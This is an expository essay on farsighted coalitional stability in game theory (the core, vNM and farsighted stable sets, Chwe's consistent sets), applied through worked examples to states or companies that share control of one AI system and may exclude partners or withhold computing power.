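# Farsighted coalitional stability and chains of defection from a shared AI

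## What does it mean for a shared AI to be stable, and what does the core overlook?

Coalitional stability is a subject in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. It concerns which joint arrangements, such as a cartel, a customs union or a governing alliance, will last when groups of members are free to break away. The older tests of stability cover only a single break and whether the group that made it gains at once. Farsighted tests also account for the further breaks it may provoke, since a party that sees these coming will judge its own move by the state in which the whole chain ends. The economist John Harsanyi raised this objection to the older tests in 1974. Twenty years later, Chwe generalized it in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, where a farsighted coalition allows for the possibility that a second coalition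 reacts to what it does, then a third, "and so on, without limit".

Several states, companies or groups may control one AI system together. Any of them could then upset the arrangement by leaving, withholding something it supplies, or joining with others to push somebody out. The literature on coalitional stability bears on whether joint control would survive such moves, although most of it never mentions AI. The answer depends a good deal on how far ahead the parties look.

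### Principals and their weights

Here, a *principal* is a party with a share of control over an AI's objectives, and a *shared AI* is one system whose objectives several principals set jointly. AI researchers took the word "principal" from economics, where it means someone on whose behalf an agent acts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) pictured two or more principals, "perhaps individuals, companies, or states", who cooperate to build or obtain an agent and care how much it will prioritise each of them. In Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which has the same set-up, the parties bargain over how much priority each receives. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) described alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives, as a negotiation among principals whose values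 may conflict.

The simplest way to represent a share of control is a weight. If two principals have utility functions $U^1$ and $U^2$, which measure how much each likes an outcome, the AI maximises $w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$, and a larger $w^1$ gives principal 1 more influence. Harsanyi proved that fixed weights are enough when the principals agree about how likely each outcome is.

Principals with different beliefs may all prefer a shared AI that lets their influence change over time, as Critch and Russell showed with an example about a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them, and a whole one is worth 30. A robot that always splits the cake gives each of them 20. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from a robot that gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, so both prefer the bet. Influence then shifts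 towards the principal whose predictions come true. The examples later in this section leave out this complication and keep each principal's influence fixed until somebody makes a move.

Critch and Russell looked for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. This condition applies to all the principals together, so it doesn't prevent two principals out of three from doing better by taking over the system and running it without the third. One has to describe what each group has the power to do in order to tell whether they would.

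### States, moves and what a group can secure

A *coalition* is any group of one or more principals that can act together. A *state* specifies who controls the AI with whom and what each principal gets. In *Coalition Formation*, a survey for the *Handbook of Game Theory*, Ray and Vohra (2013) treat those two items as the minimum and add further "tags" where a problem needs them, such as which parties have bound themselves irrevocably. For a shared AI, one might add a tag for whether the computers are running.

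*Effectivity* is the rule that specifies which coalitions can change one state into another. In symbols, $E(x,y)$ is the collection of coalitions that can turn state $x$ into state $y$, and it may be empty. Ray and Vohra include both physical feasibility and the rules of the game (laws, constitutions, voting rules) in effectivity. For a shared AI, what is physically possible and what the rules allow could easily differ. A company that owns the data centre can switch it off regardless of the charter, and a majority with the legal right to expel a member may be unable to do without something that member holds. Proposals for joint control tend to use both kinds of power. For example, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* combines votes in proportion to equity with an encrypted model whose parts the founding members hold separately.

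Let $V(S)$ be the set of payoff vectors that coalition $S$ can secure, with one number for each member. In the easy case, *transferable utility*, the coalition has a single total $v(S)$ that its members can divide however they like, so $V(S)$ contains every vector whose entries add up to at most $v(S)$. Cartel profits fit this case because one firm can transfer money to another without loss.

Influence over an AI probably isn't. *Non-transferable utility* is the case in which no payment at a fixed rate makes good a loss of influence, and the cake already shows what goes wrong. Start from an even split and move Bob's half to Alice: he loses 20 and she gains 10. Start instead with Alice holding the whole cake and move half of it to Bob: she loses 10 and he gains 20. The rate of exchange depends on where one starts. A government that loses its say over how an AI handles military questions may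 not accept any sum of money in return, or may accept one today that it would have refused last year. Robert Aumann's *Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961) extended the standard theory to games of this sort, and it is the natural setting for a shared AI. (That is an assumption about what principals want. If they regard the AI purely as a source of revenue, the easier case applies.)

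What a coalition can secure by leaving often depends on what everyone else does afterwards. A cautious reading of "secure" counts only what the members can get if outsiders respond in the worst possible way for them. Johannes Treutlein, in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), uses this reading among others, and notes that it makes the set of stable outcomes as large as it can be, because threats then discourage coalitions from forming. Ray and Vohra find this pessimism hard to defend. A cartel of producers has little reason to fear that its rivals will flood the market until profits fall to zero, because that would ruin the rivals too. Similarly, suppose two principals consider breaking away with a copy of a shared AI. If they must assume that the third will sabotage them however much this harms itself, joint control will look more stable than it is. When a situation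 is small enough, one can avoid the problem by listing every state together with what *everyone* gets in it.

### The core

The *core* is the usual test of stability. A payoff vector $x$ that the principals can reach all together is in the core if there is no coalition $S$ with a $v$ in $V(S)$ such that

$$v_i > x_i \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ of } S.$$

Game theorists call such a pair $(S, v)$ an *objection* to $x$. Every member of the coalition has to gain. All the principals together are also a coalition, so no core outcome can be replaced by one that makes everybody better off. The core also requires that no smaller coalition has an objection.

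An agreement that looks reasonable to the whole group can still be unstable. Treutlein shows this with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. It can fall outside the core even when the core is not empty, and even under the cautious reading of "secure", which makes objections as hard to raise as possible. So principals who set their weights by a respectable bargaining rule are not guaranteed a stable arrangement.

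The core can also be defined in terms of states, and the examples need this version. State $x$ is in the core if there is no coalition $S$ and no state $y$ such that $S$ is in $E(x,y)$ and every member of $S$ gets more at $y$ than at $x$. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, point out that the two versions do not differ in substance as long as every coalition is free, at any state, to form and to choose any division it can secure. Coalitions often lack this freedom. Under a voting rule, what a principal can do alone depends on who else currently has a vote, and no fixed set $V(S)$ captures that.

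Recent papers still use the core. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) applies it to agents jointly choosing among several options, where a coalition of a third of the agents can redirect a third of the probability. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) applies the same idea to voting rules that people can use to replace the voting rule itself. A rule is self-maintaining if no coalition able to replace it prefers another rule. The paper calls this a "1-step-ahead perspective" and extends it with a farsighted version.

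### Looking only one move ahead

The core rests on what *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2017) calls "myopic, or one-shot, deviations", where *myopic* means judging a move only by the state it immediately leads to. Judging moves this way can go wrong in two opposite directions, and Ray and Vohra's handbook chapter gives a small example of each.

Suppose three identical firms form a cartel in which each earns 12. If one firm leaves, it earns 16 and the two that stay together earn 8 each. If all three compete separately, each earns 9. Suppose also that firms can split up but not merge again. Any single firm then has an objection to the cartel, because it would earn 16 by leaving. But once it has left, either remaining partner does better to leave as well (9 instead of 8), and the first firm also ends with 9. The core therefore excludes the cartel because of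 a gain that lasts only one move. It contains only full competition, which is worse for every firm than the cartel. If the firms could merge again, all three would object to full competition too, and the core would be empty.

The other example, which Ray and Vohra credit to Licun Xue, has two players and three states. The payoffs are (1, 1) in state $a$, (0, 0) in state $b$ and (10, 10) in state $c$. Only player 1 can move from $a$ to $b$, and only player 2 can move from $b$ to $c$. The core consists of $a$ and $c$, and it includes $a$ because the only move from there lowers player 1's payoff. But player 2 would then move from $b$ to $c$, so a player 1 who can think two moves ahead will leave $a$, accept the temporary loss and end up with 10. State $a$ therefore should not count as stable, even though it is in the core.

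So foresight can tighten the test in some cases and loosen it in others, since state $a$ passes a test that it should fail and the cartel fails one that it arguably should pass.

The core can still be a good guide when the reaction to a defection comes slowly, because the immediate gain may then be most of what the defector cares about. Ray and Vohra's general framework handles this with a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the weight given to a payoff that arrives one period later. They treat it as a measure of how farsighted the players are. In the cartel, suppose that the other two firms split one period after the first departure. The firm that leaves gets 16 once and 9 in every later period, compared with 12 in every period if it stays. Leaving is profitable only if $16(1-\delta) + 9\delta > 12$, that is, if $\delta$ is below 4/7. A firm that impatient would behave as the core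 predicts. For a shared AI, nobody knows how long a period would be, and a few months of sole control over a powerful system might be worth more than anything that came afterwards. Most farsighted theories ignore such interim gains and count only the payoffs in the state where the chain ends.

### The exclusion example

The later sections use two examples, one for each direction in which the core can mislead. Both apply general theory to a shared AI, and each needs its own assumptions.

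In the first, principals A, B and C control an AI and have powers 3, 4 and 5. Power might stand for votes, money or computing capacity. Any group with more than half of the *current* controllers' power can exclude the rest. Influence is proportional to power among those still in control, and the principals care only about influence. (Ray and Vohra work through the same game with powers 4, 5 and 6, using a political model discussed again in a later section.) With all three in control, the total power is 12, so A's share of influence is 3/12, or 0.25. With only A and B in control, the total is 7, and A's share rises to 3/7, or about 0.43.

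| In control | A | B | C | Moves available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | any two can exclude the third |
| AB | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 | B can exclude A |
| AC | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | C can exclude A |
| BC | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | C can exclude B |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

No single principal has a majority of the total power of 12, so none can seize control from ABC in one step. Any pair can, since even the weakest pair has power 7. Within a pair, the stronger member always has a majority. "A alone" is missing from the table because A is the weaker member of both its pairs, so no sequence of moves leads there.

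We find the core by checking each row for objections. At ABC, the pair AB has an objection, since A's share would rise from 0.25 to 0.43 and B's from 0.33 to 0.57. AC and BC also have objections, because removing one principal gives each of the others a larger share. At AB, principal B objects and takes everything, and principal C does the same at AC and BC. At "B alone" and "C alone", nobody has a move, so nobody can object. The core is therefore {B alone, C alone}, which excludes every arrangement where two or three principals share the AI.

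If B suggests that it and A exclude C, the core counts A as a gainer, because A's influence would rise from 0.25 to 0.43. But B could then exclude A at the next move, nearly doubling its own influence and leaving A with nothing. C faces no such danger in either of its pairs, but its partner always does. Each of the three objections to ABC therefore needs the consent of someone who can expect to be excluded next.

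Three of the assumptions matter here. Exclusion is permanent, so a principal who loses control never regains it. The AI is worth as much to one controller as to three, which would be false if each principal supplied something the system needed. And power alone determines how influence is divided, so B cannot win A over by promising a larger share or guaranteeing that A won't be excluded.

### The withdrawal example

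The second example drops the assumption that the AI runs equally well if some principals withdraw. Principal 1 supplies the computing power for an AI that it controls jointly with principals 2 and 3, and it thinks its weight in the AI's objectives is too small. It cannot raise that weight alone, but it can suspend the supply, and then all three must agree on terms before the AI runs properly again. The numbers in this example are made up.

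| State | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 | Moves available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*: present weights | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 alone can move to *y* |
| *y*: 1 suspends supply | 1 | 2 | 2 | all three together can move to *x* or *z* |
| *z*: supply resumed, more weight for 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 alone can move to *y* |

At $x$ the only possible move is a suspension, which would leave principal 1 with 1 instead of 2. Principal 1 therefore has no objection, and $x$ is in the core. At $z$ the same move would leave it with 1 instead of 4, so $z$ is also in the core. At $y$ all three have two objections, one using $x$ and one using $z$, because each of them gets more at either than at $y$. The core is therefore {*x*, *z*}.

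The present weights are safe by that test, but it ignores what happens after a suspension. State $y$ halves everybody's payoff, so principals 2 and 3 would rather concede some influence and get 3 than stay at $y$ and get 2. If the talks end at $z$, principal 1 has doubled its original payoff by first taking a step that hurt it. There is no direct route from $x$ to $z$, and principals 2 and 3 would refuse one if there were, since it would reduce their payoffs from 4 to 3. They accept $z$ only because, after the suspension, they are comparing it with $y$ instead of $x$. Harsanyi criticised one-step reasoning with this kind of manoeuvre in mind. In Ray and Vohra's paraphrase, the intermediate state may be "only a ruse" to bring about the one that follows.

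Patience gives the supplier a reason to leave here, whereas in the cartel it keeps a firm from leaving. If the suspension lasts one period and the three then settle on $z$, principal 1 gains overall when $(1-\delta) + 4\delta > 2$, that is, when $\delta > 1/3$.

The example assumes that principals 2 and 3 cannot buy computing power elsewhere and cannot carry on without principal 1. Unlike the second player in Xue's example, who had only one sensible move, the principals here could go from $y$ to either $x$ or $z$, since all three prefer both to $y$. Principals 2 and 3 would much rather go back to $x$, where they get 4. Principal 1 has a reason to suspend supply only if it expects the talks to end at $z$.

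## How can a chain of moves upset an arrangement that no single move upsets?

The core excludes ABC, the state in which all three principals share the AI, because of objections that would not last. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose work founded game theory, described a way to discount such objections in 1944, before anyone had formally defined the core.

State $t$ *directly dominates* state $s$ if some coalition can turn $s$ into $t$ and every member of that coalition gets more at $t$. A *vNM stable set* (after the initials of its inventors) is a set $Z$ of states with two properties:

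- *Internal stability*: no state in $Z$ directly dominates another state in $Z$.
- *External stability*: for every state outside $Z$, some state in $Z$ directly dominates it.

A state is in the core only if no other state directly dominates it. Another state may dominate a member of a vNM stable set, but only if that state is outside the set.

In the exclusion example, we can find the vNM stable set $Z$ by working backwards. Nobody can move from "B alone" or "C alone", so nothing dominates them and both must be in $Z$. "B alone" dominates AB, and "C alone" dominates AC and BC, so internal stability keeps all three pairs out of $Z$. Only the pairs dominate ABC, and they are outside $Z$, so external stability requires ABC to be in $Z$. The only vNM stable set is therefore {ABC, B alone, C alone}.

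So joint control counts as stable, alongside two dictatorships. The set doesn't determine which of the three will come about, because that depends on where the principals start. They stay at ABC if they start there, but from AB they end up with B in sole control. The three-firm cartel counts as stable for the same reason as ABC. Only a state in which one firm has left dominates it, and full competition dominates that state.

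### A standard of behavior

The definition is circular, because whether one state is stable depends on which others are. Ray and Vohra write it as

$$Z = X - \mathrm{dom}(Z),$$

where $X$ contains all the states and $\mathrm{dom}(Z)$ contains those that some member of $Z$ directly dominates. $Z$ appears on both sides, so one can check a proposed set but not a single state on its own.

Working backwards got around this in the exclusion example because exclusion is permanent, but a ring of states has no final state to start from. Suppose $p$ dominates $q$, $q$ dominates $r$, and $r$ dominates $p$. If $p$ is in a vNM stable set, $q$ must be out. Then nothing in the set dominates $r$, so $r$ must be in as well, but $r$ dominates $p$. Starting from $q$ or $r$ leads to the same contradiction, so this ring has no vNM stable set. A ring of four states has two stable sets, each made up of alternate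 states. Games with transferable payoffs can also lack a stable set. William Lucas published a ten-player example in 1968, which Diamantoudi and Xue (2005) return to in *Lucas' Counter Example Revisited*.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a "standard of behavior", a list of arrangements that everybody accepts as legitimate. The list as a whole is stable because no coalition can gain by directly replacing one listed arrangement with another, and because for any unlisted arrangement, some coalition has both the power and the motive to replace it with a listed one.

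For example, suppose that any two of three principals can redistribute influence over an AI however they like. The core is empty, because two of them can always take something from the third. One vNM stable set contains the three divisions in which two principals have half each and the other has nothing. Moving from one of these to another benefits only one principal, who can't make the move alone. In any other division, at least two principals have less than half, and together they can take half each. There are other stable sets, including one in which principal 3 always has a tenth and the other two may divide the rest in any way. Either set could serve as a convention, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over the other.

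### Harsanyi's objection

ABC is in the stable set because AB would not last. The definition doesn't consider what happens to A and B after that. Here A would end up with nothing, so A has good reason to stay in ABC. But the definition can also put a state in the stable set when a farsighted principal would want to leave it.

Changing one number in the withdrawal example shows this. Suppose that principal 1 can rent its computers to somebody else during the suspension, so that it gets 2.5 at $y$ instead of 1. It now gains immediately by moving from $x$ to $y$, so $x$ drops out of the core. All three principals prefer $z$ to $y$, and nothing dominates $z$, so the vNM stable set contains $z$ but not $y$. The set also contains $x$, because only $y$ dominates $x$ and $y$ is not in the set. But $y$ is excluded because the principals would move on to $z$, where principal 1 gets 4, so principal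 1 still has reason to leave $x$, where it gets 2.

Harsanyi (1974), in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition*, made this objection in general form. A coalition may move to an unstable state in order to reach another state that it prefers to the one it left. Vohra and Ray (2018), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, say that the intermediate state may well not be credible, but that this doesn't matter.

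Harsanyi backed this up with a model of how the players reach agreement. He built a bargaining game around a cooperative game with transferable payoffs. The players' strategies determine which divisions are *stationary*, meaning that the players accept them if proposed and stop bargaining. He proposed using this bargaining game to define a stable set as the set of all stationary divisions when the strategies form an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. He required a particular kind of equilibrium, which he called canonical.

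Harsanyi's definition agrees with von Neumann and Morgenstern's in the games he called absolutely stable. In general the two differ, because players can profit from moving through an intermediate division. The bargaining model yields von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets in every game only if the players adopt strategies that deliberately discourage such moves.

### Indirect dominance

A detour is a chain of moves, possibly by different coalitions. State $t$ *indirectly dominates* state $s$ if there are states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_m$, with $s_0 = s$ and $s_m = t$, and coalitions $S_1, \dots, S_m$ such that at every step $k$

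1. $S_k$ has the power to move from $s_{k-1}$ to $s_k$, and
2. $u_i(t) > u_i(s_{k-1})$ for every member $i$ of $S_k$, where $u_i$ is what principal $i$ gets.

When its turn comes, each coalition compares the current state with the state at the end of the chain. It ignores what it gets in between and what it had before the chain began, so a coalition that moves late may end up worse off than it was at the start.

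In the original withdrawal example, $z$ indirectly dominates $x$ through $y$. Principal 1 makes the first move and prefers $z$ to $x$ (4 against 2). All three principals make the second move together, and they all prefer $z$ to $y$ (4, 3 and 3 against 1, 2 and 2). The reverse chain, from $z$ through $y$ to $x$, fails at the first move because principal 1 would have to make it and would end up with 2 instead of 4.

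Harsanyi considered two versions of the relation, which Diamantoudi and Xue define side by side. The stricter one adds a third condition, that every coalition also gains immediately from its own move:

$$u_i(s_k) > u_i(s_{k-1}) \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ of } S_k.$$

This condition changes the result for the suspension. With the computers rented out, principal 1 gains at both steps, so $z$ dominates $x$ under either version. With the original numbers, principal 1 first drops from 2 to 1, so $z$ no longer dominates $x$ under the stricter version. Harsanyi dropped the condition at the end of his paper, where he considered a modified bargaining game whose players may accept temporary losses if they expect to gain eventually. Ray and Vohra think he was right to drop it. Chwe's theory also uses the looser version, and from here on "indirect dominance" means that version.

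A chain of this kind can overturn a division that looks fair and secure. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) gives the example of a bankrupt firm that has 7 left and owes its four creditors 13, 9, 21 and 4. A group of creditors can secure whatever remains after the other creditors are paid in full. The three large creditors can therefore secure 3 together, all four can secure 7, and any other group can secure nothing. The Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each party its average contribution to the groups it might join, awards 2 to each large creditor and 1 to the small one, and this division is in the core.

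The small creditor can nevertheless do better by giving up its 1 and proposing that the third creditor take all 7. The first and second creditors now have nothing, so they reject this and propose that the third get nothing. As they can't secure anything for themselves either, the whole 7 passes to the small creditor. All three large creditors then join forces and take the 3 that they can secure, perhaps 1 each, which leaves 4 for the small creditor. Everyone who moved has ended with more than they had when they moved, although the large creditors have each lost half of their original 2. (It is far from obvious that a small creditor could hand the estate to a rival like this, and the chain depends on a generous assumption about what a coalition may impose on outsiders.)

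### The farsighted stable set

A *farsighted stable set* is a set of states that satisfies internal and external stability, with indirect dominance in place of direct dominance. Internal stability then means that no member indirectly dominates another, and external stability means that every state outside the set is indirectly dominated by some member.

Ray and Vohra explain why a coalition can't exploit this set in the way that principal 1 exploited the older one. Suppose a coalition moves from a state $s$ in the set to another state $w$. If $w$ is also in the set, internal stability implies that at least one member of the coalition does not gain. If $w$ is outside the set, external stability guarantees a chain from $w$ to some state $t$ in the set. If everyone in the coalition preferred $t$ to $s$, adding their move to the start of that chain would give a chain from $s$ to $t$. Then $t$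 would indirectly dominate $s$, which contradicts internal stability.

Looking ahead is not enough to make joint control stable. AB indirectly dominates ABC, because a single move counts as a chain and both A and B gain from it. Excluding every indirectly dominated state would therefore exclude ABC, for the same poor reason as before. Béal and colleagues call the set of remaining states the farsighted core, and find it too exclusive because it ignores whether the dominating state would itself last. The two conditions on a stable set address this by counting only chains that end inside the set.

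The definition is still circular, but Ray and Vohra describe a procedure that often gets around the problem:

1. Label as stable every state that nothing indirectly dominates.
2. Label as unstable every state that some stable state indirectly dominates.
3. Label as stable any remaining state if only unstable states indirectly dominate it. Go back to step 2 and continue until no new labels appear.

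If every state ends up with a label, the stable ones form the only farsighted stable set.

In the withdrawal example, $z$ gets the first label. The only move from $z$ is a suspension by principal 1, and no state would give principal 1 more than the 4 it already has. Since $z$ indirectly dominates $x$ and $y$, both are unstable, and the farsighted stable set is $\{z\}$. The present weights pass the core and vNM tests but fail the farsighted one.

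In the exclusion example, "B alone" and "C alone" are stable because nobody can move from them. They dominate the three pairs, which are therefore unstable. That leaves ABC, which the three pairs dominate. It would be unstable only if a chain also led from it to one of the dictatorships with the consent of all who had to move, and there are just three candidates:

- ABC to AB to "B alone" needs A's help at the start, and A would fall from 0.25 to 0.
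- ABC to AC to "C alone" also needs A's help, with the same result for A.
- ABC to BC to "C alone" needs B's help, and B would fall from 0.33 to 0.

ABC is therefore stable, and the farsighted stable set is {ABC, B alone, C alone}, the same as the vNM stable set.

The table compares the tests on all the examples so far. The column for the stricter version uses Harsanyi's extra condition of a gain at each step.

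| Example | Core | vNM stable set | Farsighted, stricter version | Farsighted stable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-firm cartel | competition | cartel, competition | cartel, competition | cartel, competition |
| Xue's three states | *a*, *c* | *a*, *c* | *a*, *c* | *c* |
| Exclusion | B alone, C alone | ABC, B alone, C alone | ABC, B alone, C alone | ABC, B alone, C alone |
| Withdrawal | *x*, *z* | *x*, *z* | *x*, *z* | *z* |
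| Withdrawal, computers rented out | *z* | *x*, *z* | *z* | *z* |

A vNM stable set always contains the core, because external stability requires every state outside the set to be dominated by a state inside it, and no state dominates a core state. A farsighted stable set need not contain the core, as Xue's example and the original withdrawal example show.

In the cartel and exclusion examples, the last three columns agree because whenever one state indirectly dominates another, it also does so directly. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (2023) mentions a general condition, called dominance invariance, under which the farsighted and myopic versions of a solution are the same. ABC therefore survives because an objection must itself lead somewhere stable, a requirement von Neumann and Morgenstern already had. Harsanyi's change matters when principals can change what the others will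 accept by making themselves worse off for a while.

### A possible chain is not a prediction

An arrangement $x$ that is indirectly dominated may still last, because indirect dominance needs only one suitable chain, and the definition doesn't require that chain to be likely. Béal and colleagues say explicitly that the coalitions may, but won't necessarily, form and carry out the moves. Dutta and Vohra say that the farsighted stable set relies on the coalitions involved being optimistic.

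Principal 1 has to be optimistic to suspend supply, since the talks could also end back at $x$. If principals 2 and 3 have a firm policy of never rewarding a suspension, and principal 1 believes it, then principal 1 expects to return to $x$ after a harmful interruption and doesn't suspend supply. Their policy resembles the strategies that discourage detours in Harsanyi's model, although his result is about games with transferable payoffs and doesn't cover this example directly.

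Such strategies don't require anyone to be short-sighted. Anesi (2010), in *Noncooperative foundations of stable sets in voting games*, studied a model of legislative bargaining and proved that, for every vNM stable set of the underlying voting game, there are equilibria in which bargaining settles on exactly that set, as long as the voters are sufficiently farsighted. In the withdrawal example, much depends on whether principals 2 and 3 can stick to their policy while the AI is idle. If the computers were rented out, the policy wouldn't help them, because principal 1 prefers an indefinite suspension (2.5) to the old terms (2).

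### When the states along the way matter

Dutta and Vohra give the usual reason for looking only at the end of a chain. If payoffs arrive only once, after the last move, a coalition should compare the final state with the present one and ignore the states in between. This fits negotiations that finish before anything takes effect. For example, three companies arguing over the charter of an AI they haven't built yet could go through a dozen provisional agreements in a week, and none would affect what the system does.

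It fits much less well if the AI is already running and each move takes months. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system will be useful for three more years and that the payoffs in both examples are amounts per year. Principal 1 gets 6 in total if it stays at $x$. If it suspends supply for $L$ years and then obtains $z$, it gets

$$L + 4(3 - L) = 12 - 3L,$$

which is more than 6 only if the suspension lasts less than two years. A slow negotiation therefore protects the present weights.

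In the exclusion example, delay has the opposite effect. A gets 0.75 over three years if ABC stays in place. If A joins B in excluding C, it gets 3/7 a year until B excludes it too. A gains overall if that takes more than 21 months, perhaps because the rules require a long notice period. B gains as well, so both would agree to exclude C even though A knows that B will later exclude it. A notice period meant to protect weaker principals could therefore make them easier to recruit against someone else.

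Harsanyi's stricter version doesn't solve this problem. It rules out a chain that begins with a loss lasting one day, but allows one in which every step brings a tiny gain, however long the steps take. If payoffs along the way matter, one has to count all of them as they arrive, as Ray and Vohra's framework does with a discount factor.

When a chain lasts for years, an intermediate state may also change while the parties are in it. After two years without principal 1's computers, principals 2 and 3 might have built their own data centre. They could then restart the AI without principal 1, and the suspension would have left principal 1 with nothing to bargain with. To represent this possibility, the description of the game must include the new state and the power of principals 2 and 3 to reach it. The three-state example omits both, so its conclusion against $x$ holds only if principals 2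 and 3 still need principal 1's computers when the talks end.

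## Which arrangements survive if a possible bad ending is enough to deter defection?

The farsighted stable set excludes the present weights $x$ in the withdrawal example, but a principal who worried that the talks might end back at $x$ could well choose not to move away from it. In 1994 Chwe proposed a test that suits such a principal. A state passes if every move away from it might lead to a stable state where at least one participant in the move is no better off than before.

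### Moves without contracts

In Chwe's setting, coalitions form freely and act publicly, but they cannot make binding contracts. The lack of contracts matters most for the examples here. Suzuki and Muto (2000) explain in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* that players who have just moved together may later move again, separately or with outsiders. In the exclusion example, B can promise to keep A on after they have excluded C, but nothing binds B to the promise. (If the principals could build the promise into the hardware, B would lose the power to exclude A, and the table of available moves would be different.) Because actions are public, everybody knows the current state when deciding what to do next, so the setting does not cover a principal who secretly copies the model.

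There is also no fixed order of moves. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2003), in *Farsightedness and Cautiousness in Coalition Formation*, count this as an advantage over models in which the parties make offers in turn. Those models give results that are sensitive to the exact procedure, and they assume that whoever joins a coalition has to stay in it. Principals who share an AI may never have agreed on a procedure for breaking up, so it seems sensible not to assume one.

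### Consistent sets

A set $K$ of states is *consistent* if it contains exactly those states $x$ that meet the following condition. For every coalition $S$ and every state $y$ that $S$ can reach from $x$ in one move, there is a state $z$ in $K$ such that

1. $z = y$, or $z$ indirectly dominates $y$, and
2. $u_i(z) \le u_i(x)$ for at least one member $i$ of $S$.

So $z$ is a possible final outcome after the move, and it deters the move because some member of $S$ would not gain. One such member is enough, since the coalition needs all its members to move. Breaking even also counts as not gaining, which matters a good deal in the withdrawal example.

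Like the definition of a stable set, this one is circular, because $z$ has to be in $K$ too. Suzuki and Muto point out that changing "there is a state $z$ in $K$" to "for every state $z$ in $K$", and adjusting the condition for states outside the set to match, gives the farsighted stable set. For a state to stay in a farsighted stable set, every possible ending inside the set must disappoint somebody who moved, whereas one such ending is enough for a consistent set. Game theorists therefore describe the movers as optimistic in the farsighted stable set and as cautious or pessimistic in the consistent set. Optimists move more readily, so fewer states survive, and every farsighted stable set lies inside some consistent set.

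A game can have several consistent sets. In the withdrawal example, both $\{z\}$ and $\{x, z\}$ are consistent. Chwe's solution is the *largest consistent set*, which contains all the others. It is the union of all sets whose members are each made safe by endings in the same set. Adding states to a set never removes a deterrent, so every member of the union is still safe. The union also contains every state that its endings make safe, because adding a missing one would give a larger set of the same kind, and the union already contains all such sets. The union is therefore consistent, and no consistent set has a member outside it.

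When the number of states is finite, a procedure that Mauleon and Vannetelbosch set out finds this set:

1. Start with all the states.
2. Delete every state from which some coalition has an undeterred move. Only states that survived the previous round count as possible endings.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

One round of deletion is often not enough. In the earlier example with payoffs (1, 1) at $a$, (0, 0) at $b$ and (10, 10) at $c$, player 1 might fear being stuck at $b$ after leaving $a$, so $a$ survives the first round. But that round deletes $b$, because player 2 can gain by moving to $c$. In the second round the chain can end only at $c$, so player 1 no longer risks being stuck at $b$, and $a$ is deleted too.

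### The procedure on the two examples

In the exclusion example, nobody can move from "B alone" or "C alone", so both survive every round. The first round deletes all three pairs because principal B can move from AB to sole control, C can do the same from AC or BC, and nobody can respond to either principal's move.

ABC survives the first round because, whichever principal is excluded, the chain might end with the weaker of the other two excluded as well. The second round starts with {ABC, B alone, C alone}. All the deterrents are still in this set, so the procedure stops. The largest consistent set is therefore {ABC, B alone, C alone}, the same as the farsighted stable set.

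The withdrawal example has a different result. Both $x$ and $z$ survive the first round, since principal 1 could suspend supply and be stuck at $y$ with a payoff of 1. The round deletes $y$ because all three principals can leave it together and gain whether they end up at $x$ or $z$.

In the second round, principal 1 no longer has to fear an endless suspension. At $z$ it gets 4 and has nothing to gain by suspending, so $z$ survives. At $x$ it gets 2, and a suspension could end at $z$ with 4 or back at $x$ with 2. The possibility of returning to $x$, which would be no gain, is enough to deter principal 1, so $x$ survives too. Further rounds change nothing, and the largest consistent set is $\{x, z\}$. It includes the old bargain, $x$, which the farsighted stable set excludes.

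Both tests give the same answer in all the other examples so far, including the cartel and the version of the withdrawal example in which principal 1 can rent out its computers and get 2.5 at $y$. In that version, principal 1 would never agree to return to $x$, so every possible ending after a suspension is better for it than $x$. Even a cautious principal would therefore suspend supply, and the largest consistent set is $\{z\}$.

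The deterrent protecting ABC is stronger than the one protecting $x$. Once the pairs are eliminated, the only stable ending after A excludes C is one in which A is itself excluded, so A would stay in ABC whether it was optimistic or cautious. Principal 1's defection from $x$ could lead to a good ending or a neutral one, so $x$ survives only if the possibility of the neutral ending is enough to deter principal 1.

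### A deterrent that costs nothing

Mauleon and Vannetelbosch object to deterrents of this second kind. In their example, a player who leaves a coalition of three ends up either as well off as before or better off. They argue that this player should leave. By the same reasoning, principal 1 should leave if it gives any weight to the chance of reaching $z$.

They therefore propose the *largest cautious consistent set*. The procedure is the same, except that a coalition has to give positive weight to every possible ending that has not yet been deleted. A state survives if, for each move a coalition could make, some choice of weights gives at least one member an average outcome no better than staying. In the withdrawal example, this deletes $x$ in the second round, because any average of 2 and 4 that gives some weight to 4 is more than 2.

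The refinement can rule out every bargain except the one the supplier likes best. Suppose that the three principals could settle on any of ten sets of weights, all of them better for everybody than a suspension, and each with a different payoff for principal 1, the supplier. All ten are in the largest consistent set, because the talks after a suspension could restore whichever bargain the suspension had upset. The refinement first removes the bargain that is worst for principal 1, since a suspension can only improve on it. The next worst bargain is then the lowest remaining ending, so the refinement removes it in the following round, and so on until only principal 1's favourite is left.

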